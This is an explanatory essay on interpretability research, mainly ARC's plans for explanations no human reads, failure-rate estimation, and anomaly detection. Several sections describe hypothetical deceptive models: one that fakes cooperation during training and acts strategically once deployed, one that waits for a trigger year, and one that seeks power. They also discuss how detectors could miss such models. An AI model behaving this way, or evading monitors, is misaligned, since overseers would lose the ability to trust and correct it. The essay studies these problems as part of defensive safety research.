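# What safety work loses when no human understands a model's mechanism

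## What is an explanation that no human reads?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying the computation inside it. A neural network takes in numbers that encode a sentence or a picture, multiplies and adds them layer after layer, and outputs numbers that represent the next word or a label. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters, and a large language model has billions or trillions of them. Training, rather than an engineer, sets these weights. The usual procedure, gradient descent, starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts all of them slightly in whatever direction reduces the network's errors on a large set of examples.

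Training produces a working program that nobody wrote. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe neural networks as grown rather than built and emphasize how odd the resulting ignorance is. Researchers know every weight exactly, and they can rerun any computation and change any number in the middle of it. They still do not know how the model does its task, much as a biologist who could see every molecule in a cell might not know how the cell works.

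The mechanism of a behaviour is the internal computation that produces it. A mechanistic explanation derives the behaviour from the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. Anyone can measure how often a model gets sums right by giving it a thousand sums, but a mechanistic explanation would have to derive that figure from the weights and activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require it to follow the model's own steps, so they don't count an account as faithful if it arrives at the same outputs by a different route.

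Much of the field's vocabulary refers to parts of such accounts. A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that represents something, such as a topic or an intention. Features seldom correspond to single neurons, so researchers have to search for them. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that splits the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving this tool lower priority (AI Frontiers, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, 2025). A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out one identifiable part of the computation. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to or subtracts from the activations while the model runs, which changes the model's behaviour but not its weights.

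Nearly all of this work has aimed at explanations for human readers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi name a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise beyond their training examples. They argue that the project is intractable if this conjecture is false. Some researchers would rather not depend on it.

### Why drop the reader?

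The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wants explanations that algorithms can find and use. Paul Christiano gave the reasoning in late 2022 in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* His example is a model that predicts what a camera will show, and that often predicts a smiling human face. The model may do this because it represents a person standing in front of the camera, or because it represents somebody tampering with the camera to make it show a face. Both mechanisms produce the same prediction, but safety depends on which one is at work. An explanation that distinguishes them has to be correct and specific, but it doesn't have to be short or make sense to anyone. Christiano therefore thought that finding a human-comprehensible explanation was likely to be "a significantly higher bar" than finding any explanation at all.

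If no human has to read an explanation, finding one also becomes a search problem, given a formal definition of an explanation and a procedure that scores candidates against it. Gradient descent already does this kind of task well. Christiano's example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which has 175 billion parameters. One might hope that explaining a simple regularity in its output, such as the words "happy" and "smile" tending to occur together, needs at most as many parameters as the model. A person who read one parameter a second without sleeping would need about 5,500 years to read an explanation of that size. The size is manageable for a computer, since training has already found 175 billion good weights once, and a second search of the same size could run alongside the first. If the search simply tried every possibility, finding the explanation would take no longer than finding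 the model. If it proceeded by small changes, each small change to the model would have to require no larger a change to the explanation. Christiano thought it very plausible that an argument for small random changes would extend to gradient descent.

He then showed that the simple hope is false as it stands. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. These rules can be stated in perhaps 200 bits, but a correlation between cells might be due to the behaviour of one particular, enormous pattern, so an explanation can be arbitrarily more complex than the rules. To repair the hope, Christiano considered gliders, which are patterns that travel across the grid. Gliders can produce a strong correlation only because the simulation is big enough for them to keep appearing by chance, so a search that uses as much computing power as the simulation would find them too.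 This led him to a weaker conjecture, that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. In 2022 he had neither a strong argument for it nor a convincing counterexample, and in *Returning to ARC* (2026) he still puts the corresponding bet at less than even odds.

An unread explanation is one that an algorithm can use but no human has understood. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, a reader asked what one would look like for a chess engine, given that nobody could find the rules of chess in it. A reply on ARC's behalf accepted most of this, and said that the explanation should make it possible to predict how often the engine wins from a given position with less computation than playing the games out. According to the reply, the explanation might also yield the rules of chess to someone who already had a precise question that those rules answered. It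 would not let anyone explain the rules to a human, because no human had any part in defining the process.

### Scoring an explanation without a reader

People usually judge an explanation by whether it helps them understand why something happens. An explanation that no human reads has to be judged some other way.

Mathematical proof is the obvious candidate for an explanation that no human reads, and ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains why ARC rejects it for large networks. It starts from work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who trained a small language-model-style network on a simple algorithmic task and then wrote several proofs of lower bounds on its accuracy. The longest kind of proof checks every possible input and gives the tightest bound. The shortest states in one line that the network is at least 0% accurate,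 which is worthless. The proofs in between exploit structure in the network, and the shorter they are, the looser their guarantee. This is because a proof must allow for the worst case in every interaction between the network's parts, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question, and these allowances add up.

ARC's alternative is the heuristic explanation, which gives a best guess based on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what somebody or something has pointed out. The guess can be revised when more structure is found. Mathematicians already reason this way informally. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that estimate. An estimate that comes from a heuristic explanation, such as one of a model's accuracy, is called a mechanistic estimate. For the small network that Gross and his colleagues studied,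 ARC's estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

To compare one heuristic explanation with another, ARC proposes surprise accounting. The question is how surprising a behaviour remains once the explanation is on the table, and the unit is the bit, which is the surprise of correctly calling one toss of a fair coin. The total has two parts:

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

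The first part penalizes every feature of the explanation that happened to work out, so nobody can get a good score by adding special assumptions. The second part penalizes whatever the explanation leaves to chance.

ARC works this through on a logic circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE when both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate when at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. Eight inputs feed both a top half and a bottom half. Each half is a tree of seven AND or OR gates, with NOT gates scattered among them, that narrows the eight inputs down to one output, and a final gate joins the two halves. The arrangement looks random. Yet the circuit outputs TRUE whatever the inputs are. The accounts for four successive explanations look like this:

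| What the explanation points out | Explanation (bits) | Behaviour, given the explanation (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Eight inputs that can each be TRUE or FALSE make 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Without an explanation, we treat the output for each combination as a fair coin toss. All 256 outputs are TRUE, so the total surprise is 256 bits, one per output.

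We can now use the fact that the final gate is an OR. Stating this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times in four, so each TRUE has a surprise of log₂(1/0.75), about 0.415 bits, and 256 of them total 106.25 bits.

The NOT gates come next. Every gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, and together with the two inputs to the final gate this makes 15 pairs. In the eight pairs nearest the circuit's inputs, one member has a NOT gate and the other doesn't. In the other seven, both members have one or neither does. Pointing out these 15 facts takes 15 bits. In the first layer the two halves receive exactly opposite values, a correlation of −1. If the AND and OR gates are still presumed random, the two gates in a pair are different half the time, which preserves the opposition, and the same half the time,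 which on average destroys it. The correlation therefore halves at each layer, to −0.5, then −0.25, then −0.125 at the final gate. An OR gate outputs FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE. With this correlation the chance of that drops from 0.25 to 0.25 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.21875, so the chance of TRUE rises to 0.78125, and 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) is about 91.17 bits.

The last pattern is that each AND gate in the top half corresponds to an OR gate in the bottom half, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so this adds 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half computes the exact negation of the top half. The final gate therefore receives a statement and its negation, one of which is always TRUE, so no surprise remains. There is no point in looking for a better explanation, because ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at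 random and copying it in negated form, and so knows that any further structure would be accidental.

A program could count the facts in the explanation, work out the probabilities and add up the logarithms without anyone understanding the point about De Morgan's laws. ARC hopes to use the score on neural networks in this way, by setting up a generic explanation with adjustable parameters and letting gradient descent adjust them to make the total surprise as low as possible. In this example a person can also see why the output is always TRUE, but the scoring doesn't depend on that. It would work the same way if the best-scoring explanation consisted of a million unrelated patterns that nobody could make sense of. ARC makes a similar allowance for networks that have memorised facts, and accepts a lookup table if no explanation scores better.

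ARC describes the score as measuring how much understanding an explanation contains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect understanding with compression, but their example of a zip file is a reason to use the word "understanding" carefully. A zip file compresses a document, but it is far from obvious that it helps anyone understand the document better.

The example makes the method look better than it is in two ways. First, a person found the patterns by looking. Second, the final answer depends on the step with the NOT gates, but that step improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit, so the score alone would have given very little indication that a search was on the right track. ARC itself has described surprise accounting as an informal framework with many missing details.

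### Absent, unread and partly understood

A model whose mechanism nobody understands may be in one of three situations, and arguments about "black boxes" tend to run them together.

There may be no explanation at all, as is the case for frontier models today. Christiano says he can measure how many randomly generated mathematics problems GPT-5.6 solves, but cannot predict the number by analysing how the model works. ARC cannot yet produce explanations that meet its own standard, even for the simplest networks.

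There may be an explanation of a model's mechanism that nobody has read. An algorithm could use it to derive mechanistic estimates. It could also flag an output that the model produced for a different internal reason than usual, which ARC calls mechanistic anomaly detection. The people in charge would see the estimates and the flags.

Someone may also have a partial understanding, a true but incomplete account that is enough for some purpose. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gives examples in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In 2022 researchers traced a simple behaviour of a language model to a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. Each head has 64 channels, and the account left out the model's other main type of component. More recently Gao and his colleagues explained behaviours of roughly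 similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, in circuits that are often simple enough to understand fully in a day. Gao says the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models that were meant to be easier to interpret, while the 2022 team studied an existing model. Even so, people can evidently understand some pieces of some networks, and they could do so even in a model whose full explanation no one has read.

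Most of what people know about the dangers of opaque models comes from models with no explanation at all. When an explanation exists but no human reads it, the loss is narrower. Safety work loses only what people could have added to that explanation by partly understanding the model themselves.

Full human understanding is a poor baseline for measuring the loss if, as a commenter on Gao's post argued, it is unattainable. If it means that one person can answer any question about a model without handing the question to another system, it fails because the world is very detailed and AI systems take in more of that detail than one person can hold. Letting the person take as long as they like over each question and look up only what is relevant doesn't help, because to be sure of an answer they would have to know that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. A weaker standard would accept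 good heuristic arguments in place of certainty. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this standard, but noted that some network components compensate when a researcher disables others ("self-repair"), and that some attention heads push against the answer the rest of the network favours. Either can make a plausible explanation of a circuit wrong. The commenter added that settling for heuristic arguments already gives up most of the ambition.

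Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, has reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. His reasons are technical barriers and a lack of time, since competition may push companies to deploy very capable systems before the research is done. Christopher Potts of Stanford is less pessimistic. His *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) addresses the worry that faithful explanations become useless as systems grow more complex. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that we built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand.

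The comparison with biology is a good one, though it does not support the ideal of full understanding, since no biologist holds a whole cell in mind either. Biologists rely on partial accounts spread over many people, and medicine has done a great deal with them. Gao allows that fully understanding neural networks might be impossible, and the commenter who criticizes him still wants much of the research to go ahead because it may open up new ways of working on models. The commenter's objection therefore works against full understanding but not against partial understanding. Partial understanding should count among the things safety work would lose without a human reader.

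### What might go missing

Suppose that ARC succeeds, and that safety researchers have unread explanations and nothing else. Four things could be missing.

People who cannot read an explanation of a model might find it harder to diagnose and repair the model. Gao compares understanding a mechanism to using a debugger, which lets a programmer stop a program and look inside. Programmers without a debugger make the program print messages as it runs, and they learn a little at a time from confusing output. When they use a debugger, they suddenly notice how many of their assumptions were wrong. Without an explanation they can read, people may have to work on a model in the same slow way as programmers who rely on printed messages, unless an algorithm can do the debugging for them.

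Failures might also go unnoticed when nobody reads the explanation. A specified failure is one that somebody has described precisely enough to test for, and an algorithm can use an unread explanation to estimate how likely it is. If nobody has described a failure this way, it is unspecified. The reply about chess is relevant here because people can get information from that kind of explanation only by asking a precise question.

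Gao expects future AI to look very different from today's models, and he wants knowledge that will still apply to it. A person who understands why a safety method works has some idea of which changes would break it. If the explanation is instead a few hundred billion numbers that describe one model, it may be of no use for the model's successor.

The remaining worry is trust. Developers may need to persuade a regulator with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is unclear whether regulators or the public would accept an argument with a step that no human can follow.

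The evidence on all four is indirect, because no unread explanation of a frontier model exists and so nobody has seen a safety team try to work with one. It comes from cases in which a person looked inside a model and found something useful, cases in which people corrected a model without knowing what caused the problem, and other fields that rely on results nobody understands. The cases in which a human reader helped may overstate how much one is needed, since the alternative was usually no explanation at all rather than a good explanation that an algorithm could use.

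## What can safety work still do with an explanation nobody has read?

The loss to safety work depends on what an algorithm could do with an explanation nobody has read. ARC has three uses in mind. The algorithm could estimate how often a model fails in some specified way, even when the failure is too rare for testing to catch. It could flag an output that the model produced for an unusual reason. It could also predict how a model will behave on inputs unlike its training examples, and a developer could build that prediction into training. All three are still plans. ARC doesn't have the explanations they require, and the experiments so far use small models or cruder tools.

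### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of its inputs, and a tester runs it on N inputs drawn at random. The expected number of failures is Np, so the tester needs about 1/p runs to expect one. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is only about 63% when N = 1/p. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3/p runs.

If the failure rate p is one in a billion, the tester needs a billion runs to expect a single failure. If each run takes a minute, as a short task for an AI agent might, that is about 1,900 years of running time, or nearly two years with a thousand copies of the model running at once. One failure is also too few to estimate p precisely. The relative error of an estimate from N runs is about 1/√(Np), so estimating p to within 10% takes 100 expected failures, or 100 billion runs. A developer who stops after a million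 clean runs can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about three in a million, which would still allow up to about 3,000 failures a day in a model that handles a billion requests a day.

If an event occurs at rate p, guessing that the rate is zero gives a lower mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) than estimating it from fewer than about 1/p runs. The error is p² for the guess and p(1 − p)/N for an estimate from N runs. But the guess doesn't help anyone who needs to know whether the rate is one in a billion or one in a million.

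Deduction can avoid this limit because it doesn't require observing the failure. Suppose a model fails only when three internal conditions hold at once, each of which holds for one input in a thousand. If an explanation lists the three conditions and no connection between them, the estimated failure rate is (1/1,000)³, or one in a billion. Even if an algorithm had to run the model to measure how common each condition is, 100,000 runs would give each frequency to within about 10%. The estimate depends on the explanation being accurate, though. If the three conditions always occur together, the true rate is one in a thousand, a million times higher than the estimate.

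Such small probabilities matter because they depend on which inputs the model receives. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests on today's inputs would almost never trigger the failure, but in 2032 nearly every input might. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) reports that his team has tried several methods of estimating the probability of rare events in language models with one to four layers.

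ARC conjectures that for every network architecture and every possible setting of the weights, there is an explanation, roughly no longer than the model itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the model's average output at least as accurately as random sampling would with the same amount of computation. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. The algorithm has to deduce its estimate from the model's structure, so it may not simply run the model many times and take the average. A failure rate is one such average output, since we can score each output 1 if it is a failure and 0 if it isn't.

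This definition has a loophole. The sentence "the average is 0.42" is very short, and if it is true, it gives a perfect estimate. ARC closes the loophole by giving the model a second input, called a context, and choosing it at random only after the explanation is fixed. Each context has its own average, and an explanation of limited length is too short to list them all.

Under the conjecture, a mechanistic method only has to match sampling, but it has to do so for every setting of the weights, including random ones with little structure to exploit. Training puts a lot of structure into a model and sampling ignores all of it, so ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling in the worst case will do much better on trained models. It has to do much better to estimate the rate of one-in-a-billion failures, because a million runs will almost certainly show none, and an estimator that only matched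 sampling could return zero too. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano states a bolder conjecture, that on every problem mechanistic estimates improve faster with added computing power than the best empirical method does.

### Flagging an output produced for an unusual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to identify which outputs are bad, which a failure rate can't do. Christiano introduced it in 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, with the example of a diamond in a vault. Cameras watch the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show. The model could make the same prediction whether the diamond is safe, someone has swapped it for a fake, or someone has tampered with the cameras.

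To tell these cases apart, people collect trusted situations, in which they are sure that nobody tampered with anything. An algorithm searches for an explanation of why the model predicts, in those situations, that the diamond will stay on camera. When the model makes the same prediction about a new situation, the algorithm checks whether that explanation still accounts for it, and raises an alarm if it doesn't. In ARC's notation, f(x) is a number that describes the model's output on input x, and E[f] is its average over the trusted situations. For a new input x*, the algorithm has to work out how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the same causes that make f vary in the trusted situations.

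The alarm should go off when the model handles an input in an unusual way, even if the input is ordinary, and not when it handles a strange input in its usual way. The algorithm needs a record of which parts of the computation normally account for the prediction, but nobody has to know that one of those parts represents a diamond.

A clever thief would have trouble getting round the check. The usual explanation for the diamond's steady image on camera is that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames of video, the arrangement has changed, so the explanation no longer applies. Christiano argues that the explanation would fail even for a replica exact to the last atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't shift them, but here a very large disturbance happened to put them all back. If a thief did something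 that kept the diamond on camera for the usual reason, Christiano thinks we could plausibly define that as not stealing it.

The same check might expose a model that only pretends to cooperate. In training, such a model answers honestly because it has worked out that it must to survive, so its answers depend on what it believes. Once deployed, it chooses its answers strategically. Christiano hopes that honest and strategic answering count as different mechanisms even though they involve the same parts of the model. Developers could then shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case. He concedes that this may not be enough when the stakes are high, since even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

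The main difficulty is defining "the usual reason." Suppose the trusted situations include no floods, and one day the vault floods and the security system saves the diamond by pumping out the water. The cameras show a diamond because it is there, but it is there because of something that has never happened before. If "the usual reason" is defined narrowly, the algorithm will raise a false alarm here and in many other harmless new situations. If it is defined too broadly, the algorithm will miss real betrayals. A model that wants power may cooperate in training because that serves its long-term aims, and later betray its developers for the same reason. Under a broad enough definition, that is the usual reason, so the algorithm would not flag the betrayal.

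ARC expects some false alarms of the flood kind. Its proposed remedy relies on half-finished tampering, which tends to leave traces. If we delete half of a tamperer's actions, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty stand. Deleting half of an honest security system's actions may let a thief get the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it has gone. An algorithm could remove parts of a plan, predict the camera images again, and treat disagreement between cameras as a sign of tampering. ARC acknowledges that this fails when a thief attacks the cameras and the security system defends them. Removing half of the defence also makes the cameras disagree, so the algorithm would mistake the defence for tampering.

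Any explanation of a model trained on real data has to accept some facts without explaining them. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and no analysis of its weights will turn up a deeper reason. But if the explanation can also accept, without explaining it, that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, it is useless for safety. ARC hopes to find a scoring rule for explanations, along the lines of surprise accounting, that settles how much of each regularity needs explaining, so that nobody has to draw the line by hand. Under that rule, the search for explanations would have to account for a hidden motive that doesn't affect training performance, without wasting effort on thousands of other details that don't affect it either. Nobody has such a rule. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* lists separating what a model has learned about its environment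 from its computational machinery as one of ARC's goals.

The two objections show that "flag anything unusual" is not yet a definite instruction, but they don't show that the idea must fail. A formal method for explaining real networks would probably be useful even if anomaly detection did not work.

### Tests on "quirky" models

Researchers can test the idea without ARC's explanations by using simpler measures of whether a model is working as usual. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to switch between two ways of answering. The models were trained to answer as well as they could when a question mentioned a name such as "Alice", and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned a name such as "Bob". The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment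 of a text and several other topics.

An earlier version of these datasets used only the two names, so a detector could succeed by checking whether "Alice" appeared. Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind. They built their detectors from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with names not used to build them. This usually made the task harder, and it made it more like the real problem, in which people can check only the easy cases but need the detector to work on the hard ones.

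Most of the detectors measured how far the model's activations on a new question lay from its activations on the trusted ones. Others used estimates of how much each attention head affected the answer, or counted the sparse-autoencoder features that were active on the new question but had never been active on the trusted ones. Each detector's score was the probability that it would rank a random Bob question as more anomalous than a random Alice question. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

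| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Population | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked for every model and task. Among those built from trusted questions alone, the best averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. On a few tasks there was nothing to detect, because Llama never learned to treat the two kinds of name differently. Failures on the population task can be explained by an extreme shift between the two sets, since the right answer was always "true" in the trusted set and never "true" for the Alice questions in the test set. The failures on the sentiment task have no such explanation, because the models did learn the quirk and the average detector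 did no better than chance. The best detector did better, but someone without the labels would not have known which one it was.

In one experiment on Llama, using features that a person might have been able to read gave a detector no advantage. Sparse autoencoders are built largely to give people features they can interpret, yet a detector based on them averaged 0.74, the same as one that used raw activations. The two detectors' scores had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks. However, Johnston and colleagues had trained the autoencoders on the original model, not on the quirky version.

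They conclude that such detectors may already be good enough for low-stakes uses but not for high-stakes ones. This gives ARC some reason for optimism, because the detectors measure whether activations are statistically unusual and contain no explanation of the answer, so a method based on real explanations might do much better. But the quirks were simple ones that the researchers had planted, and real deception would be harder to detect.

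### Training against a predicted failure

When developers catch a model misbehaving, they can penalize the behaviour in further training. Christiano worries that the model may then learn to avoid the penalty rather than the behaviour. For example, two models could behave identically in training even though one always tells the truth and the other does so only while it believes it is in training. An ordinary loss, the measure of error that gradient descent reduces, can't distinguish them because it depends only on how they behave on the training inputs.

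ARC plans to find an explanation of why a model does well in training, then use it to deduce how well the model would do elsewhere, such as on inputs that make clear training is over. The deduced accuracy should stay high for a truthful model and drop sharply for one that is truthful only while it believes it is in training. If developers penalize that predicted drop in the loss, gradient descent will steer away from models of the second kind. They can do this without knowing how the model represents the belief that it is in training, and without staging an imitation of deployment that a capable model might recognize as a test.

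This use needs a more reliable explanation than an alarm does. Gradient descent can lower the loss in any way available, so if the explanation overlooks some of the ways accuracy can collapse, training may produce a model that fails in one of those ways. According to *Returning to ARC*, ARC has not recently spent much time on how to define such a loss, because it expects finding explanations at all to be harder.

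### How far ARC has come

Christiano describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, an idea the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the "no coincidence principle". If simulated billiard balls keep drifting to one side of the table, physicists expect to find out why, and Christiano says people nearly always have found explanations in such cases. He thinks this bet is very likely to hold for neural networks too. The second bet is that an explanation is not much harder to find than the behaviour it explains, and he gives this less than even odds.

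ARC is starting with untrained networks because it is hard to design estimation methods that work well on trained networks, even tiny ones. It studies multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network in which each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The weights are random, and the task is to estimate the network's average output over random inputs.

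For a single neuron, deduction is much more efficient than sampling. If the total follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is 1/√(2π), about 0.399. Estimating it to within 1% by sampling would take about 21,000 runs. In the next layer, though, the inputs no longer follow a bell curve, so the algorithm has to track how they depart from one. It can carry forward their averages, the correlations between them and, with much more computation, their skew. Whatever it leaves out causes errors that grow from layer to layer. In 2026 ARC published methods that beat sampling on wide networks but break down as the networks get deeper.

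ARC then launched a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, with the competition platform AIcrowd. Entrants write a program that takes a network's weights and estimates the average output of its neurons within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. Phase 1 began in June 2026, with networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), entrants had about 1/15,000 of the computation the organizers had used to get the reference answers by sampling. The rules allowed any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected that the best possible methods would not use sampling.

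AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), by the contestant jamesrahenry, surveys what other entrants published. One team tested a new deductive method on 30 newly generated networks. It reduced the error by 77% compared with one of ARC's methods, but was still about eight times less accurate than a carefully designed sampling scheme on the same networks. Another team replaced the averages and correlations inside a standard deductive method with their true values, and calculated that even then the method would have come about fifth on the public leaderboard. The final ranking may differ, since AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries when Phase 2 opened.

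For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to give methods like ARC's a better chance. This seems to have worked. In *Everything we tried*, the contestant 504aldo reports that deduction beats pure sampling about 200-fold on these networks. That is one entrant's measurement, made with a lot of help from a language model, and submissions stay open until 17 October 2026. The two phases suggest that deduction beats sampling when a network is wide enough for its depth. In a separate experiment, jamesrahenry found that the depth at which sampling overtakes deduction rises from about 24 layers at a width of 64 to more than 48 at a width of 1,024. These results don't show that deduction works on trained networks, where the safety questions arise.

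The contest also produced estimates that worked for reasons nobody knew. According to jamesrahenry, two teams independently found that multiplying one formula's answer by about 0.992 makes it three times as accurate, and no one can derive that number. ARC says in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in finely tuned constants and opaque code optimized by language models, and that the prize will go to whatever most improves its understanding of estimation. ARC is prepared to leave the explanation of a particular network unread, but it wants people to understand the method that turns explanations into estimates.

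In August 2026 Christiano put ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%. To achieve them, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models, including models trained on real-world data, automatically and efficiently, and use those explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot. It would have to do so before broadly superhuman AI makes human researchers obsolete. He sees the programme mainly as a backup, since he gives existing alignment methods a 20–30% chance of breaking down before that point. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

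### What people have to specify

Even if ARC succeeds completely, people will still have to specify what its algorithms should estimate. To estimate how often a model would undermine human control, somebody has to supply a program that sorts outputs into those that undermine it and those that don't. If the program fails to detect some way of undermining control, the estimate may be very precise and still leave out the failures that matter most. To predict how a model will behave after training, somebody has to choose what to measure and on which inputs. A forecast of accuracy, for instance, doesn't show whether the model is manipulating the people who read its answers.

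Anomaly detection needs the least human understanding, because nobody has to describe the failure in advance. People only have to supply examples of the model behaving properly. But if the model was already deceiving its overseers in those examples, the algorithm will classify deception as normal. An alarm shows only that the model did something for an unusual reason, and somebody still has to find out what that reason was.

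## Can a model be diagnosed and repaired if nobody knows the cause?

When developers learn that a model fails, they usually want to find the cause and remove it. Gao's comparison with a debugger suggests that they will do both badly if they can't see what the model is doing. The easiest way to find out how seeing this helps is to study a model small enough for a person to read every weight.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Each of these networks reads the list one number at a time. After each number, every neuron's new value is a weighted sum of that number and all the neurons' previous values, or zero if the sum is negative. At the end, the network gives every position in the list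 a score, and its answer is the position with the highest score.

### What people learned by reading the weights

The smallest network that ARC analyses in detail has two neurons and 10 parameters. Its input lists contain only two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. The network gets about one list in 13,000 wrong, and ARC derived this error rate from the weights.

Call the two numbers x₀ and x₁, and plot each possible list as a point on a plane. Because the neurons replace negative totals with zero, lines from the origin divide the plane into six wedges. Within each wedge, the second position's score minus the first position's score is

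a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the weights and on the wedge. If the result is positive, the network answers "second". That is the right answer whenever x₀ is larger than x₁, so a perfect network would switch its answer exactly on the line x₀ = x₁. Four of the wedges lie entirely to one side of this line, and the sizes of a₀ and a₁ there guarantee the right answer. The line runs through the other two wedges, which lie on opposite sides of the origin. In those two the network is perfect only if a₀ and a₁ are equal, and they differ by about 1 part in 2,048.

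The network switches its answer along a line, which the mismatch tilts by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The network gets a list wrong if the list falls between the tilted line and the true one. These lists form two wedges, one on each side of the origin, which together cover about 1/2,048 of a radian. ARC draws the numbers from a bell curve that makes all directions on the plane equally likely, so the error rate is this angle divided by the 2π radians in a full circle, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the rate ARC measured. The derivation takes a handful of arithmetic operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to get that close.

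ARC then used the analysis to build a network by hand that makes no errors. All ten of its weights are +1 or −1. After reading x₀, the first neuron holds x₀ and the second holds −x₀, with any negative value replaced by zero. After reading x₁, they hold x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, again with any negative value replaced by zero. For the list 3, 5 the neurons first hold 3 and 0, then 2 and 0. The first position's score is the first neuron minus the second, which is 2, and the second position's score is the opposite, −2, so the network correctly outputs "first".

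The next network has four neurons and 32 parameters, takes lists of three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. The number of wedges grows exponentially as the lists get longer, so checking each one soon becomes infeasible. ARC looked for approximate symmetries in the weights that reduced the number of checks. This gave an estimate about as efficient as sampling, and also led to a hand-built network that is right 99.99% of the time. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the trained network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one.

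The third network has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, takes lists of ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC has not managed to explain it, but did find neurons whose values it could describe. One holds roughly the largest number seen before the latest one. Another holds the amount by which the latest number raises that maximum. Others combine these values into the largest number in the list with one particular entry left out. Leaving out an entry changes the maximum only if that entry was the largest, and the result is then the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten of these maximums and is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 neurons rather than 16.

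These hand-built networks are new designs rather than repairs, because nobody corrected the trained weights. The distinction hardly matters for the 10-parameter network, whose hand-built weights have the same signs as the trained ones once the neurons are rescaled, but it matters a great deal for the 432-parameter network, because ARC can't match most of the trained neurons to anything in its own design. People learned a good way to do the task from the trained network. This helps only if they can write a program for the task themselves, and nobody can write a language model by hand.

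The 432-parameter network also shows that people can understand part of a model without being able to estimate its accuracy as well as sampling does. ARC could describe five of the neurons, but most of the other eleven have dense connections, and the errors in its approximate descriptions add up. An explanation that nobody reads would provide the estimate without giving anyone insight into the network.

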